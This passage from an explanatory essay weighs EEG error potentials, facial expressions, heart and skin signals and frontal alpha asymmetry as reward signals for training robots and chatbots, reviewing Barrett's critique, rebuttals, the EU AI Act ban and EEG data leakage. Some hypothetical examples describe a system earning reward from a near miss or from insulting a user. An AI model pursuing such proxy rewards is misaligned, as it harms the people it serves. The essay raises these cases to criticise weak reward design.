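Rare errors may be more surprising and so easier to detect, but this would not help much. Even if the decoder caught all 20 mistakes, only 9% of the errors it flagged would be real. False alarms are the main problem, and specificity would have to rise from 80% to about 99% to restore the original 63%.

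A defender of ErrPs could reply that the robot does not need to trust any single penalty. If the robot loses one point for each detected error and *e* is its error rate, its average penalty is

0.8*e* + 0.2(1 − *e*) = 0.2 + 0.6*e*

The penalty still falls as the robot makes fewer errors, so if false alarms are random, training with enough data would favour the better policy. But this takes much more data when errors are rare. Suppose a designer compares two versions of a robot and wants the difference in their average penalties to be twice its standard error. This takes about 220 actions from each version if they err on 30% and 15% of actions, but about 37,000 from each if they err on 2% and 1%. At five seconds per action, someone in an EEG cap would have to watch each of the more accurate versions for more than 50 hours.

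Part of this increase occurs because errors are rare. Even a perfect detector would need about 1,200 actions from each version to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 1%. The decoder's mistakes account for the remaining thirtyfold difference.

The calculation also favours the decoder by assuming that false alarms are random and that the person stays attentive. If surprise causes false alarms, they will be most common in response to new behaviour, including improvements. A person who watches a nearly faultless robot for 50 hours will probably become bored and less attentive.

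### Unnoticed errors and unshared goals

An observer may be unable to see an error, as when a robot undertightens a bolt inside a sealed housing. Other errors are in plain view but too small for the person to notice. Achanccaray and colleagues cite Iwane and colleagues (2023) on how ErrPs reflect both the size of an error and the individual's perceptual threshold. A trained inspector and a new employee could therefore give a robot different rewards for the same crooked weld.

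Experiments with obvious errors overstate how many errors a decoder would catch in ordinary use. If the person notices only half of the robot's errors, a decoder that detects 80% of noticed errors and has a 20% false-alarm rate will detect 80% of that half and, by chance, 20% of the rest, so its real sensitivity is 50%. If someone discovers the loose bolt a week later, any ErrP will come far too late for the training algorithm to connect it to the action that caused it.

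An ErrP can also mislead when the person sees the error but does not share the robot's goal. Participants in the virtual-reality experiment had no stake in whether the avatar got its glass, but they still responded when it missed. Musco and colleagues (2025, *Cerebral Cortex*) describe an fMRI study by de Bruijn and colleagues in which people watched a partner make errors. The errors activated the posterior medial frontal cortex, which includes the likely source of ErrPs, and the activation did not differ between cooperation and competition. People usually welcome an opponent's mistake, so the response seems to have depended on the failure rather than on what the observer wanted. However, Musco and colleagues call the fMRI evidence on this limited and inconclusive, and fMRI might miss a brief difference that EEG would detect.

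If ErrPs behave the same way, a cleaning robot that tries to throw out someone's old letters but drops them back onto the desk could produce an error response in the owner, even though the owner is relieved. If the robot throws the letters out smoothly while the owner assumes they are junk mail, it could produce no response.

EEG may be able to detect a person's own standards. Achanccaray and colleagues also list a study by Iwane, Billard and Millán (2023) that used EEG to infer individual criteria for how a robot arm should reach around an obstacle. In a task like this, the person accepts the robot's destination and objects only to how much room it leaves around the obstacle. It is less clear what an ErrP could reveal when the person objects to the destination itself, especially if the robot announced the destination in advance and then went there.

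## Barrett's critique of reading basic emotions from faces

A camera can record a person's face without a sensor cap, and people seem to read one another's faces all day. A designer might therefore reward a robot when the person watching it looks happy and penalise it when they look angry. The designer would be inferring an emotion from the person's facial movements, then approval from the emotion. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, is the best-known critic of the first inference.

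### Basic and constructed emotions

According to basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, evolution gave humans a small set of emotions, each with a characteristic facial expression. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. In this account, an angry person lowers their brows, widens their eyes and tightens their lips, and other people recognise the scowl because the ability to read such expressions evolved alongside the expressions.

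The theory treats each expression as a prototype, which a person may add to or show only in part. People also follow display rules, social norms about what to show, as when a waiter smiles at a rude customer. But the theory still predicts that the prototype will appear often and distinctively enough for others to identify the emotion.

*Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* describes Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, which holds that people construct emotions by combining bodily feelings with the situation and with concepts they have learned. Someone who expects to meet a bear may experience a pounding heart as fear, and a similar pounding at the start of a race as excitement. If emotions form this way, we have little reason to expect the same facial expression in every case of anger.

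The case against reading emotions from faces does not depend on this theory. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on the six emotions and said they were not judging Ekman's theory or anyone else's. Two of the five authors, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, had published studies that treated posed scowls and gasps as expressions of anger and fear, which the review also criticises. Someone who believes in basic emotions could accept the critique, because if anger is an evolved state that display rules usually hide, a camera will usually miss it.

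### Four conditions

Barrett and colleagues argue that an observer can infer an emotion from a facial expression only if four conditions hold. For anger and scowling, the conditions are:

1. *Reliability.* People usually scowl when they are angry.
2. *Specificity.* People seldom scowl when they are not angry.
3. *Generality.* Both of these hold for different people, situations and cultures.
4. *Validity.* Independent evidence shows that the people whom researchers counted as angry really were angry.

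The first two conditions concern how likely a person is to scowl when angry and when not angry. Bayes' rule requires both probabilities for the reverse inference from a scowl to anger. If any of the four conditions fails, Barrett and colleagues recommend calling the movement a scowl and not describing it as anger.

### How often angry people scowl

Barrett and colleagues treat a rate of 70% or more as strong reliability, 40 to 69% as moderate and 20 to 39% as weak. They adapted these thresholds from work by Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner. Keltner, a psychologist, is now one of the main defenders of the view that facial expressions signal emotion.

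The rates fall well short of the top threshold. The review cites a meta-analysis of 47 studies and 3,599 participants in which the predicted expression appeared in an average of 19% of emotional episodes. The average for individual emotions ranged from 15% to 25%. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) later separated complete expressions from partial ones. The complete expression accompanied the emotion about 13% of the time, and counting partial expressions raised the figure to 23%. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

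Estimates of how often angry people scowl also depend on what counts as a scowl and which studies are included. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said that people scowl in about 25% of angry episodes. In a later Scientific American essay, *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, Barrett put the figure at about 35%, including partial scowls. Even at the higher figure, software that relied on scowls would miss about two-thirds of angry episodes.

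*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, argues that their data support the opposite conclusion. It points out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology.

Both sides can be right about the numbers because they ask different questions. Durán and Fernández-Dols found an average correlation of .30 between how intensely people reported feeling an emotion and how intensely they showed the predicted expression. This is good evidence for a theorist that faces and feelings are connected, but it is discouraging for a designer who wants to know what one person feels, because differences in reported feeling account for only 9% of the variation in expression.

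### How often people scowl for other reasons

*Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* (Russell, 2015) shows a photograph of the basketball player LeBron James, whose face fits the prototype for surprise. In the full picture, James is looking up at the hoop. Most studies do not count cases like this, in which the expression appears without the emotion, so Barrett and colleagues could not calculate an average false alarm rate.

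Barrett co-wrote *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021), which analysed 604 photographs of actors portraying detailed scenarios. In one scenario, a biker leaves a bar just as someone backs a Porsche into his Harley. A group of 839 people rated the emotions in the written scenarios without seeing the photographs, and three trained coders recorded which facial muscles each actor had moved.

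The team then measured how closely each pose matched the predicted expression, using the formula

*m* = 2 × (movements in both) / (movements in the pose + movements in the prediction)

If the predicted expression has four movements and the actor makes six, three of which match, then *m* is 6/10, or 0.6. Of the 13 emotions in the study, only fear, happiness and surprise showed both moderate reliability and moderate specificity. Awe also had a high match score, but only two scenarios evoked it.

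Le Mau and colleagues report that the actors scowled in about 30% of their portrayals of anger, and that half of all scowls occurred in scenarios about something else. Since 128 of the 604 scenarios were about anger, the actors must have scowled in roughly 8% of the other portrayals. A scowl therefore raised the chance that the scenario was about anger from 21% to about 50%, but someone who treated every scowl as anger would still be wrong half the time.

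When the team kept only the most intense scenarios, the average false-alarm rate across nine expressions rose from 58% to 77%, possibly because intense scenarios more often evoked several emotions at once.

Each photograph captures a single instant, and the actors were portraying emotions that they may not have felt. Good actors may also avoid clichés, which would make their expressions more varied than other people's. The study is therefore better evidence about how skilled people communicate emotion than about how often an angry person scowls in everyday life.

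Other participants rated the actors' faces alone, the scenarios alone, and the faces together with their scenarios. Ratings of the combination had a median correlation of .84 with ratings of the scenario alone and .66 with ratings of the face alone. People seem to use the situation to work out what a face means, so software that analyses only the face lacks much of the information that human observers rely on.

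### Other people and places

Ekman's most famous evidence for universal expressions comes from the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who had little contact with outsiders. Ekman asked them to show how they would look in situations such as the death of a child. 34 American students then watched recordings of nine Fore people and had to choose one of six emotions for each pose. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a recent review, describes Americans as recognising these poses with high accuracy, but the results Barrett and colleagues give are mixed.

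| Intended emotion | Students who chose it |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 73% |
| Sadness | 68% |
| Anger | 51% |
| Disgust | 46% |
| Surprise | 27% |
| Fear | 18% |

The students did no better than chance on surprise and fear. The Fore were also posing, and people usually match the predicted expressions more closely when they pose than when they react spontaneously. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in a small, remote society. The claim that people everywhere scowl when angry was therefore largely untested in the societies that would provide the strongest test.

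More researchers have studied how people in such societies interpret faces. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea tend to interpret the wide-eyed gasp, the supposed expression of fear, as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of Tanzania. Even a shared movement can have different uses. A quick raise of the eyebrows can express thanks or begin a flirtation. In Samoa it can mean "yes", but in Japan it is an impolite way for adults to greet each other.

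### Checking against the emotion itself

Researchers have to decide who is angry before they can find out whether angry people scowl. Barrett and colleagues argue that no bodily measurement can determine this, so researchers rely on participants' reports, observers' judgements or their own assumptions about what a situation provokes. In one early experiment, researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away and interpreted the resulting scowls as anger, though the babies could not report what they felt. One of the researchers, Joseph Campos, later concluded with colleagues that such movements reflect distress more generally.

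Inaccurate self-reports are a problem for both sides of the debate, as they are for researchers looking for a criterion for approval. If people report their emotions inaccurately, the measured correlation between faces and feelings will be too low. For example, if the reports have a reliability of .50 and the facial measurements are perfect, a measured correlation of .30 corresponds to a true correlation of about .42. Errors in self-report could therefore hide part of the connection, but they would have to be very large to hide a close match.

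### Why multiple choice inflates agreement

Much of the confidence in universal expressions comes from studies of how people label faces. Barrett notes that Westerners choose the expected word about 85% of the time when they match posed faces to a list of emotions. A 2002 meta-analysis covered 87 such studies with more than 22,000 participants. Barrett and colleagues point out that 83 of them used multiple choice, and only four used spontaneous expressions.

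Participants given a list of emotion words must choose one, even if they would otherwise have said that a scowling person looked confused or hungry. The list also raises the scores of people with only partial knowledge. Suppose the options are the six basic emotions and someone can recognise only that a smile looks pleasant. They will label every smile "happiness", because it is the only clearly pleasant word on the list. If they guess among the other five words for the remaining faces, they will average 33% correct across the six expressions, twice the rate of random guessing.

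Participants can also choose labels by elimination. Russell describes experiments in which children and adults first matched several standard faces to the usual words. They then labeled an unfamiliar face from a list that included the made-up word "pax". Participants tended to choose "pax" because they had already used the other words, so they agreed on a label that had no meaning.

Ekman and Keltner addressed part of this objection in a 2014 reply to a newspaper article by Barrett. They cited a study by Haidt and Keltner in which people in India and the United States described faces in their own words and still largely agreed. Barrett and colleagues accept that some agreement remains without a word list, but they describe it as moderate for posed faces and weak for spontaneous ones.

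Neither kind of study shows that the labels are correct. The people in the photographs were usually posing, so there was often no felt emotion to check the participants' answers against.

### Six million videos

In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues analysed internet videos instead of posed photographs. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, English-speaking raters in India labelled the expressions in 186,744 clips of one to three seconds. The team used their answers to train a neural network to apply 16 labels, such as "amusement", "pain" and "triumph".

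A second network identified the social context, such as a wedding or a weightlifting session, of three million videos from 144 countries. The team then checked which expressions appeared in which contexts. Because the second network might have used people's faces to identify the context, the team repeated the analysis on another three million videos, this time identifying the context only from the words in their titles and descriptions. The results were similar but slightly weaker.

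Across 12 world regions, 70% of the pattern of associations between expressions and contexts was the same. For example, faces labelled "triumph" often appeared at sporting events, and faces labelled "amusement" appeared with practical jokes. In Anwar's report for the University of California, Keltner says this supports Darwin's view that emotional expression is universal.

Barrett called the use of video and context a step forward but objected to the labels. The raters could choose only emotion words, so they could not say that someone was scowling. Nobody knew what the people in the videos felt. The raters also all came from one country, so the network applied one group's interpretations to the whole world.

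This objection leaves part of the finding intact. If the team had used the label "expression 7" instead of "triumph", the expression would still appear at sporting events in many parts of the world, which would be surprising if facial movements were arbitrary local customs. But the study cannot show that people who make this expression feel triumphant. Alan Cowen, its first author, agreed, telling Scientific American that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". A robot's designer needs this missing information most, because the robot often knows what situation a person is in but not how the person feels about it.

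### Replies from Ekman, Keltner and Cowen

Ekman and Keltner also argue that Darwin claimed universality only for a selected set of expressions, so evidence about other expressions does not count against his claim. They cite an experiment by Ekman and Wallace Friesen in which Japanese and American participants made the same expressions in private but different ones in public. In their view, more than 100 later studies of spontaneous expressions support the same conclusion.

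Barrett and colleagues focus on that selected set, and the meta-analyses of spontaneous expressions still found only weak reliability. Russell adds that display rules can make the theory impossible to refute. If happy people smile except when a display rule applies, any result will fit the theory unless researchers specify the rule in advance. Display rules are also a practical problem, because someone who knows that a camera is scoring their face is not in private. A robot would therefore be reading faces in the conditions where Ekman expects expressions to be least revealing.

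*Mapping the Passions* replies differently, arguing that a test of six emotions does not show what faces can reveal in general. Combinations of face, voice, body and context might convey many more states. Barrett and colleagues respond that there is too little research on other emotions to tell. One search they cite for the six standard emotions returned more than 700 entries, while a similar search for seven others, including love, shame and guilt, returned fewer than 70.

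Cowen and Keltner have since tested the larger set against people's own reports. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos. Participants described their feelings by choosing from 34 emotions. The team then used the recorded expressions to predict the average feelings each video evoked.

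The predictions were good when the team averaged many people's expressions, with correlations of .70 in the United States and .80 in Japan. With only one person's face, the correlations fell to .26 and .14. The 2024 paper notes that this modest result agrees with earlier meta-analyses of the six emotions.

Averaging helps because people react very differently to the same video. The team estimated that one American's reaction captured 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average American expression, and one Japanese person's captured 3.1%. By the team's formula, ten Americans would capture about 63%, but matching that would take more than 50 Japanese participants. A video website could average thousands of viewers' faces, but a household robot has only a few people to watch.

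Two features of the experiment limit how well these figures apply to household robots. The instructions told participants to use their faces expressively, because some people in a pilot study had suppressed their reactions. The main analysis also compared each person's expression with other people's reports, so it measured how well a face indicates what a video usually makes people feel. A robot would need to infer what a particular person felt, including when their reaction was unusual.

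The two sides now partly agree. Keltner has written that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with an emotion, and Barrett accepts that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict. They still disagree about how uniform emotional expressions are, and about whether richer data could make readings of individuals accurate enough to use. Nothing in the replies supports treating a single smile or scowl as a measurement of what someone feels.

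### What recognition software measures

Emotion recognition software can report three different things, and evidence for one of them does not establish the others.

| Output | What developers can check it against |
|---|---|
| The brows lowered | The judgement of a trained coder |
| Most raters would call this anger | The answers of new raters |
| This person is angry | Evidence about the person's own state |

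The first output describes only movement. Coders use the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers each visible movement, such as raising the inner eyebrows. Barrett and colleagues report that software agrees with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, front-facing, posed images. In a 2017 competition that used less controlled images, accuracy was below 83%. Le Mau and colleagues had people code the actors' photographs because the software kept getting certain movements wrong.

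Testing software on skilled performers can also give misleading results. *What's in a face* used a commercial program, FaceReader, to compare posed expressions by trained actors and untrained people. The program gave the actors higher intensity scores for the emotions they were trying to show. Ordinary users are likely to produce fainter signals, especially when they are not posing.

For the second output, developers usually train a model on raters' labels and treat those labels as the correct answers (ground truth). Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) state explicitly in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* that their model predicts the meanings people attribute to faces. They trained it on 423,193 expressions that participants in six countries made by imitating photographs. The participants also rated the expressions in their own languages.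 If raters mistake concentration for anger, even a model that predicts their labels perfectly will make the same mistake.

Raters also disagree, and the usual way of combining their answers hides this. If two raters hear anger in a voice and one hears sadness, a majority vote records only anger. Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, criticise this practice from within the field that develops emotion recognition. They argue that the disagreement often reflects real ambiguity, which developers should model instead of discarding.

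Larsen and colleagues also applied three ready-made models to the same recorded utterances, one analysing the words, one the voice and one the face. All three chose the same emotion for only 4.18% of the utterances, and each chose a different one for 54%. Three models guessing at random among six emotions would all agree about 3% and all differ about 56% of the time.

The low agreement does not show which model was wrong, or that all of them were. Words, voice and face can convey different things, as in sarcasm, and developers had trained the models on different data. But a designer who used one of these models as a reward could get a very different training signal by switching to another with the same emotion labels.

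Larsen and colleagues propose replacing categories with continuous scales, such as how pleasant or energetic an emotion is. This would preserve more of what raters perceive, but the ratings would measure what the person feels only if they came from that person or the developers checked them against other evidence.

### The European workplace ban

Article 5 of the EU AI Act limits who can be measured with sensors or cameras by banning systems that infer emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Act defines emotion recognition systems as those that identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data.

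The European Commission's *Recital 44*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the reasons. It refers to serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems and lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" among their shortcomings. Barrett and colleagues had identified the same three shortcomings in the research. The recital shows that their critique, or one very like it, reached legislators, but it adds no new evidence that the critique is correct.

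The ban matters for AI training because many of the people who rate AI systems do so as paid work. If a company in the EU filmed its raters, inferred their emotions and used the results to train a chatbot, this would probably fall under the ban even if the company never used the results to judge the raters. Their consent would not obviously help, since the only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the restrictions also cover recruitment and probation periods, so a company could not avoid them by filming only applicants.

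The recital also cites the imbalance of power at work. A rater who thinks they could lose their job for looking bored has a reason to fake interest, which would make the data less accurate as well as the treatment unfair. The workplace ban does not apply to private use of an assistant at home. Software that only records facial movements may fall outside the definition, but a company that converted those movements into a happiness score would be inferring an emotion, even if it called the score "approval".

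### Polite, nervous and amused smiles

Even if software could identify every emotion correctly, a designer would still have to infer approval from the emotion. When the evidence is a smile, either inference can be wrong, the one from face to emotion or the one from emotion to approval.

People often smile to be polite. Russell describes a 1979 study in which bowlers who were happy but not interacting with anyone rarely smiled. Barrett and colleagues cite two studies of judo fighters who had just won. Only 8 of 55 in one study and 25 of 119 in the other made a Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and supposedly indicates genuine happiness. Interaction with an audience predicted these smiles better than how happy the fighters said they were. Similarly, a visitor might smile at a talking reception robot that gives wrong directions and not at an accurate wall map.

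A nervous smile can accompany disapproval. Russell cites research in which people smiled when they were embarrassed, in pain or losing a game. Someone might also smile when a robot arm swings too close to their hand. Software could look for other signs of tension, but it could not identify a happy smile from wrinkles around the eyes alone, because people can deliberately make a Duchenne smile, which includes those wrinkles, when they are not happy.

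Software can correctly identify a smile as amusement and still misjudge whether the person approves of what they were given. For example, someone who asks a translation program for a formal apology and gets an absurd sentence about a goat may laugh with real pleasure, then have to write the apology themselves. Better emotion recognition would detect their amusement more reliably, but not their disapproval of the translation.

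People can also approve without smiling. Someone following a useful but difficult explanation may lower their brows in concentration. If the software classifies this as anger, it will penalise the explanation even though it is helping them.

A deliberate smile is better evidence of approval than a spontaneous one. A person can smile at a robot to tell it that it did well, as they might nod or press a button, but such a smile is explicit feedback. The camera makes this feedback easier to give but reveals nothing the person did not choose to express.

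## Emotion inferred from the heart, the skin and the brain

*Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes skin conductance, heart activity and EEG as difficult to control consciously. This is the main reason to prefer them to facial expressions, since people can fake a smile more easily than they can make themselves sweat. But a signal that is hard to fake may still have many causes. People sweat more when they are afraid, excited or in a warm room.

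### Heartbeats and sweat

Heart rate is the number of beats per minute, and heart rate variability is how much the time between beats varies. If one person's heartbeats are always 1,000 milliseconds apart and another's alternate between 900 and 1,100, both have a heart rate of 60, but only the second has any variability. Much of the variation comes from breathing, because the heart tends to speed up as a person inhales and slow down as they exhale. People can therefore partly control their heart rate variability by breathing slowly.

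Skin conductance is how easily a small electric current passes through the skin, usually measured on the fingers or palm. Sweat conducts electricity, so conductance rises when the sweat glands become more active. Researchers distinguish the overall level, which drifts slowly, from brief rises that often follow an event such as a loud noise.

The autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat, breathing, digestion and sweating without deliberate effort, affects both heart and skin signals. It adjusts the body to what the person is doing or about to do. For example, standing up raises the heart rate regardless of what the person thinks of the robot beside them.

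### Valence and arousal

Many systems place an emotion on two scales instead of naming it. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to highly activated. Contentment is pleasant with low arousal, while fear is unpleasant with high arousal. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* cites research in which skin conductance and pupil size mainly tracked arousal, while heart rate and facial muscle activity tracked valence.

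Larsen and colleagues, who favour rating emotion on scales of pleasantness and arousal, found that arousal ratings varied widely among recorded utterances that raters had labelled "happy". But these two scales also miss some differences between emotions. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, yet an angry person may confront a robot while a frightened one may back away.

Skin conductance mainly tracks arousal. Valence is closer to approval, though neither scale measures it. A car rewarded for raising its passenger's skin conductance could earn that reward with a near miss. If the designer rewarded lower skin conductance instead, the car would earn less for a beautiful route that thrilled the passenger than for a dull one.

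### Two hundred studies of bodily responses

Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, combined about 200 laboratory studies of healthy adults, with 8,443 participants in total. Researchers in each study provoked an emotion, for example with a film or by harassing the participant, and measured how the body changed from its resting state. Barrett was one of the two senior authors, so the analysis is not independent of the critique of facial expressions.

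The team compared two hypotheses. The "fingerprint" hypothesis is that each emotion has a distinctive pattern of bodily changes that appears, with small variations, in nearly every episode. The "population" hypothesis, which follows from Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, is that episodes of anger differ because the body prepares for different actions. Shouting in anger requires different support from the heart and lungs than freezing does.

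The table gives some of the average changes, in standard deviations.

| Emotion | Heart rate | Heart rate variability | Brief skin conductance responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | −0.18 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | −0.02 | 0.45 |
| Neutral | 0.21 | −0.09 | 0.15 |

Skin conductance responses increased by similar amounts in all five emotions. They might help a system detect that a person is feeling something, but not whether it is happiness or anger. Heart rate also rose in both happiness and anger, so a faster heartbeat alone does not show whether an emotion is positive or negative. None of the changes in heart rate variability was statistically significant.

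Studies of the same emotion also disagreed with one another. Real differences between results, rather than sampling error, accounted for 65% of the variation in heart rate findings for anger and 83% for fear. The team checked whether the type of participant, the way researchers provoked the emotion or the quality of the recording explained these differences. None of these sets of factors explained more than 5% of the variance in the emotions the team could analyse.

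This is strong evidence against a simple fingerprint. It is weaker evidence that the body was adapting to each situation, because Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that few of the studies varied the situation in enough detail to test that.

An earlier review of 134 studies by Sylvia Kreibig was more favourable. According to *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, Kreibig found that anger usually raised heart rate and lowered heart rate variability. Siegel and colleagues object that Kreibig reported the most common response without giving larger studies more weight. In their own analysis, fear raised heart rate almost as much as anger did, so a faster heartbeat is not specific to anger.

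A combination of signals might still identify an emotion when no single signal can. To test this, Siegel and colleagues trained a classifier on the average results from each study, and it identified the emotion in 76 of 241 cases, or 31.5%. Anger was the emotion in 75 of the 241 cases, so a program that always answered "anger" would have done almost as well. A serious weakness of the test was that most studies had measured only a few of the signals, so the team had to estimate more than half of the values, which may have obscured real patterns.

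### Classifiers that do separate emotions

Classifiers have done much better when researchers recorded many signals from each person. Kragel and LaBar (2013), in *Multivariate pattern classification reveals autonomic and experiential representations of discrete emotions*, used film and music clips to evoke fear, anger, sadness, surprise, contentment and amusement. A classifier that used heart, skin, breathing and stomach activity was 58.0% accurate, well above chance. Another that used participants' own reports was 88.2% accurate, so asking people was a better way to find out which of these emotions a clip had evoked.

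The first classifier's success need not contradict the meta-analysis. A classifier can separate two emotions even if neither has a fingerprint, because it only has to determine which of two patterns an episode is closer to. The invented episodes below illustrate this.

| Episode | Heart speeds up | Sweating increases | Breathing quickens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, first | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anger, second | Yes | No | Yes |
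| Anger, third | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fear, first | Yes | No | No |
| Fear, second | No | Yes | No |
| Fear, third | No | No | Yes |

A classifier could sort all six episodes correctly by labelling an episode as anger when it shows two or more of the changes. Yet no single change occurs in every episode of anger, and each one also occurs in fear. Siegel and colleagues compare such patterns to the average middle-class American family, which had 3.13 members in 2014, although no real family has 3.13 members.

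A designer might reasonably accept a rule that works, whether or not it describes a fingerprint. But the rule has to work on new episodes, and the evidence for that is less encouraging. Siegel and colleagues point out that Stephens and colleagues had used the same clips in 2010 and found a different pattern from Kragel and LaBar's. Researchers also typically choose clips that separate the emotions as clearly as possible, according to *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization*, whereas the events of an ordinary evening at home are not selected this way.

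Some patterns do generalise beyond the clips. In *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain*, Kragel, Knodt and colleagues (2016) took patterns of brain activity that distinguished deliberately evoked emotions and looked for them in people at rest. The patterns predicted the feelings people reported at the time, so they cannot have reflected only the sights and sounds of particular clips. But the study used brain scans, which provide much more information than a robot would get from a heart monitor.

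Taschereau-Dumouchel, Kawato and Lau (2019) found that felt fear and its bodily signs do not always match (*Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates*). A person whose palms sweat near a robot might be hiding their fear, or might not be afraid.

### Frontal alpha asymmetry

The most popular EEG measure of emotion compares the two sides of the forehead. Researchers usually treat alpha power as an inverse marker of activity, as *Is love right?* explains, so less alpha on the left suggests that the left frontal cortex is more active. *Changes in negative affect and resting-state EEG power* gives a common formula for the difference:

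asymmetry = ln(right alpha power) − ln(left alpha power)

If alpha power is 6 on the right and 4 on the left, the asymmetry is ln(6/4), or about 0.41. Swapping the two values gives −0.41. A positive score therefore suggests relatively more activity on the left.

Many researchers took a positive score as a sign of positive feeling. *Issues in localization of brain function* describes the long-standing view that left frontal activity accompanies pleasant moods and right frontal activity unpleasant ones. It contrasts this with a later view that the left side is involved in approaching things and the right in avoiding them. *Frontal EEG Asymmetry of Mood* notes that the two views usually lead to the same predictions, which makes them hard to tell apart. For example, joy is pleasant and makes people approach, while fear is unpleasant and makes them withdraw.

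Anger is a useful test of the two views because it is unpleasant but often makes people approach its target. In *The effect of manipulated sympathy and anger on left and right frontal cortical activity*, Harmon-Jones and colleagues (2004) found that insulting participants increased their left frontal activity and decreased their right. The effect was weaker when participants already felt strong sympathy. A 2001 study by Harmon-Jones and Sigelman, listed in UNSW's *Select Publications*, had linked the same response to experienced anger and aggression.

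A designer who believed the older view might reward a chatbot whenever the user's asymmetry score rose. Suppose a useful answer leaves the score at 0.1 and an insult raises it to 0.4. The chatbot would receive more reward for the insult, although the user found it unpleasant and disapproved of it.

Even if the score measures approach, it does not measure approval, since people approach things to attack them as well as to enjoy them. It may not measure approach reliably either. People who read insulting comments about themselves while lying down have reported anger without showing the usual asymmetry.

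Larger studies raise doubts about the asymmetry itself. In *Frontal Alpha Asymmetry as a Marker of Approach Motivation?*, Wacker used data from 740 people who rested, viewed pictures and did a guessing task. These activities should have produced different levels of approach motivation, but they did not reliably change the asymmetry, which was also unrelated to participants' self-reported personality traits.

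Research on depression supports the same conclusion. If the asymmetry reflected a general tendency to positive feeling, depressed people should tend to score differently from other people. *No relationship between frontal alpha asymmetry and depressive disorders* (Kołodziej, Magnuski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 270 analyses of data from five studies. Only 13 were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

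*Asymmetric hemisphere activation in tenderness* accepts that the measure's link with lasting traits is controversial, but defends the measure by arguing that many experiments have linked it to momentary motivation. The results from the 740 people weaken this defence but don't refute it, because pictures and guessing games probably provoke a much milder reaction than an insult does.

This possibility should worry designers, because most of what an assistant does is closer to showing someone a picture than to insulting them. If only strong provocation changes the score, ordinary good answers would not consistently raise it, and making people angry could be one of the few dependable ways to do so.

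People can also learn to alter the asymmetry deliberately. In another 2001 experiment on the UNSW list, Allen, Harmon-Jones and Cavender used biofeedback, in which people receive information about their own signals, to change participants' frontal asymmetry. The participants' reported emotions and facial muscle activity changed too, which is some of the better evidence that the asymmetry is connected with emotion.

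### What a decoder learns from film clips

Modern decoders usually combine many features of the EEG instead of relying on one formula. Researchers often test them on public datasets such as DEAP and SEED. In DEAP, 32 people each watched and rated 40 one-minute music videos. In SEED, 15 people watched positive, neutral and negative film clips. A decoder can score very highly on these datasets without detecting emotion.

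Suppose researchers cut each DEAP recording into one-second windows and randomly assign 80% of them to training and the rest to testing. About 48 windows from each video then go into the training data and 12 into the test data, all with the same label because the participant rated the video as a whole. The decoder can learn to recognise the video from the brain's response to its flicker or rhythm, or from the state of the electrodes during that minute, and then give the label it learned for that video. This is data leakage, in which information that would be unavailable in real use raises the decoder's test score.

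The effect can be large. If a participant found half of the videos pleasant and half unpleasant, a decoder that recognises the video in 90% of windows and guesses the rating in the rest will be 95% accurate. On new videos, the same decoder will be 50% accurate, which is no better than chance.

Leakage also occurs when researchers record all the examples of one category together (a block design). A decoder can then learn to tell early recordings from late ones instead of happy from sad. The same problem can arise in workload experiments where the hard trials always come last. Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models*, identified it in studies that tried to identify from EEG which letter a person was writing. The decoders tended to confuse letters written at neighbouring times rather than letters that require similar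 movements.

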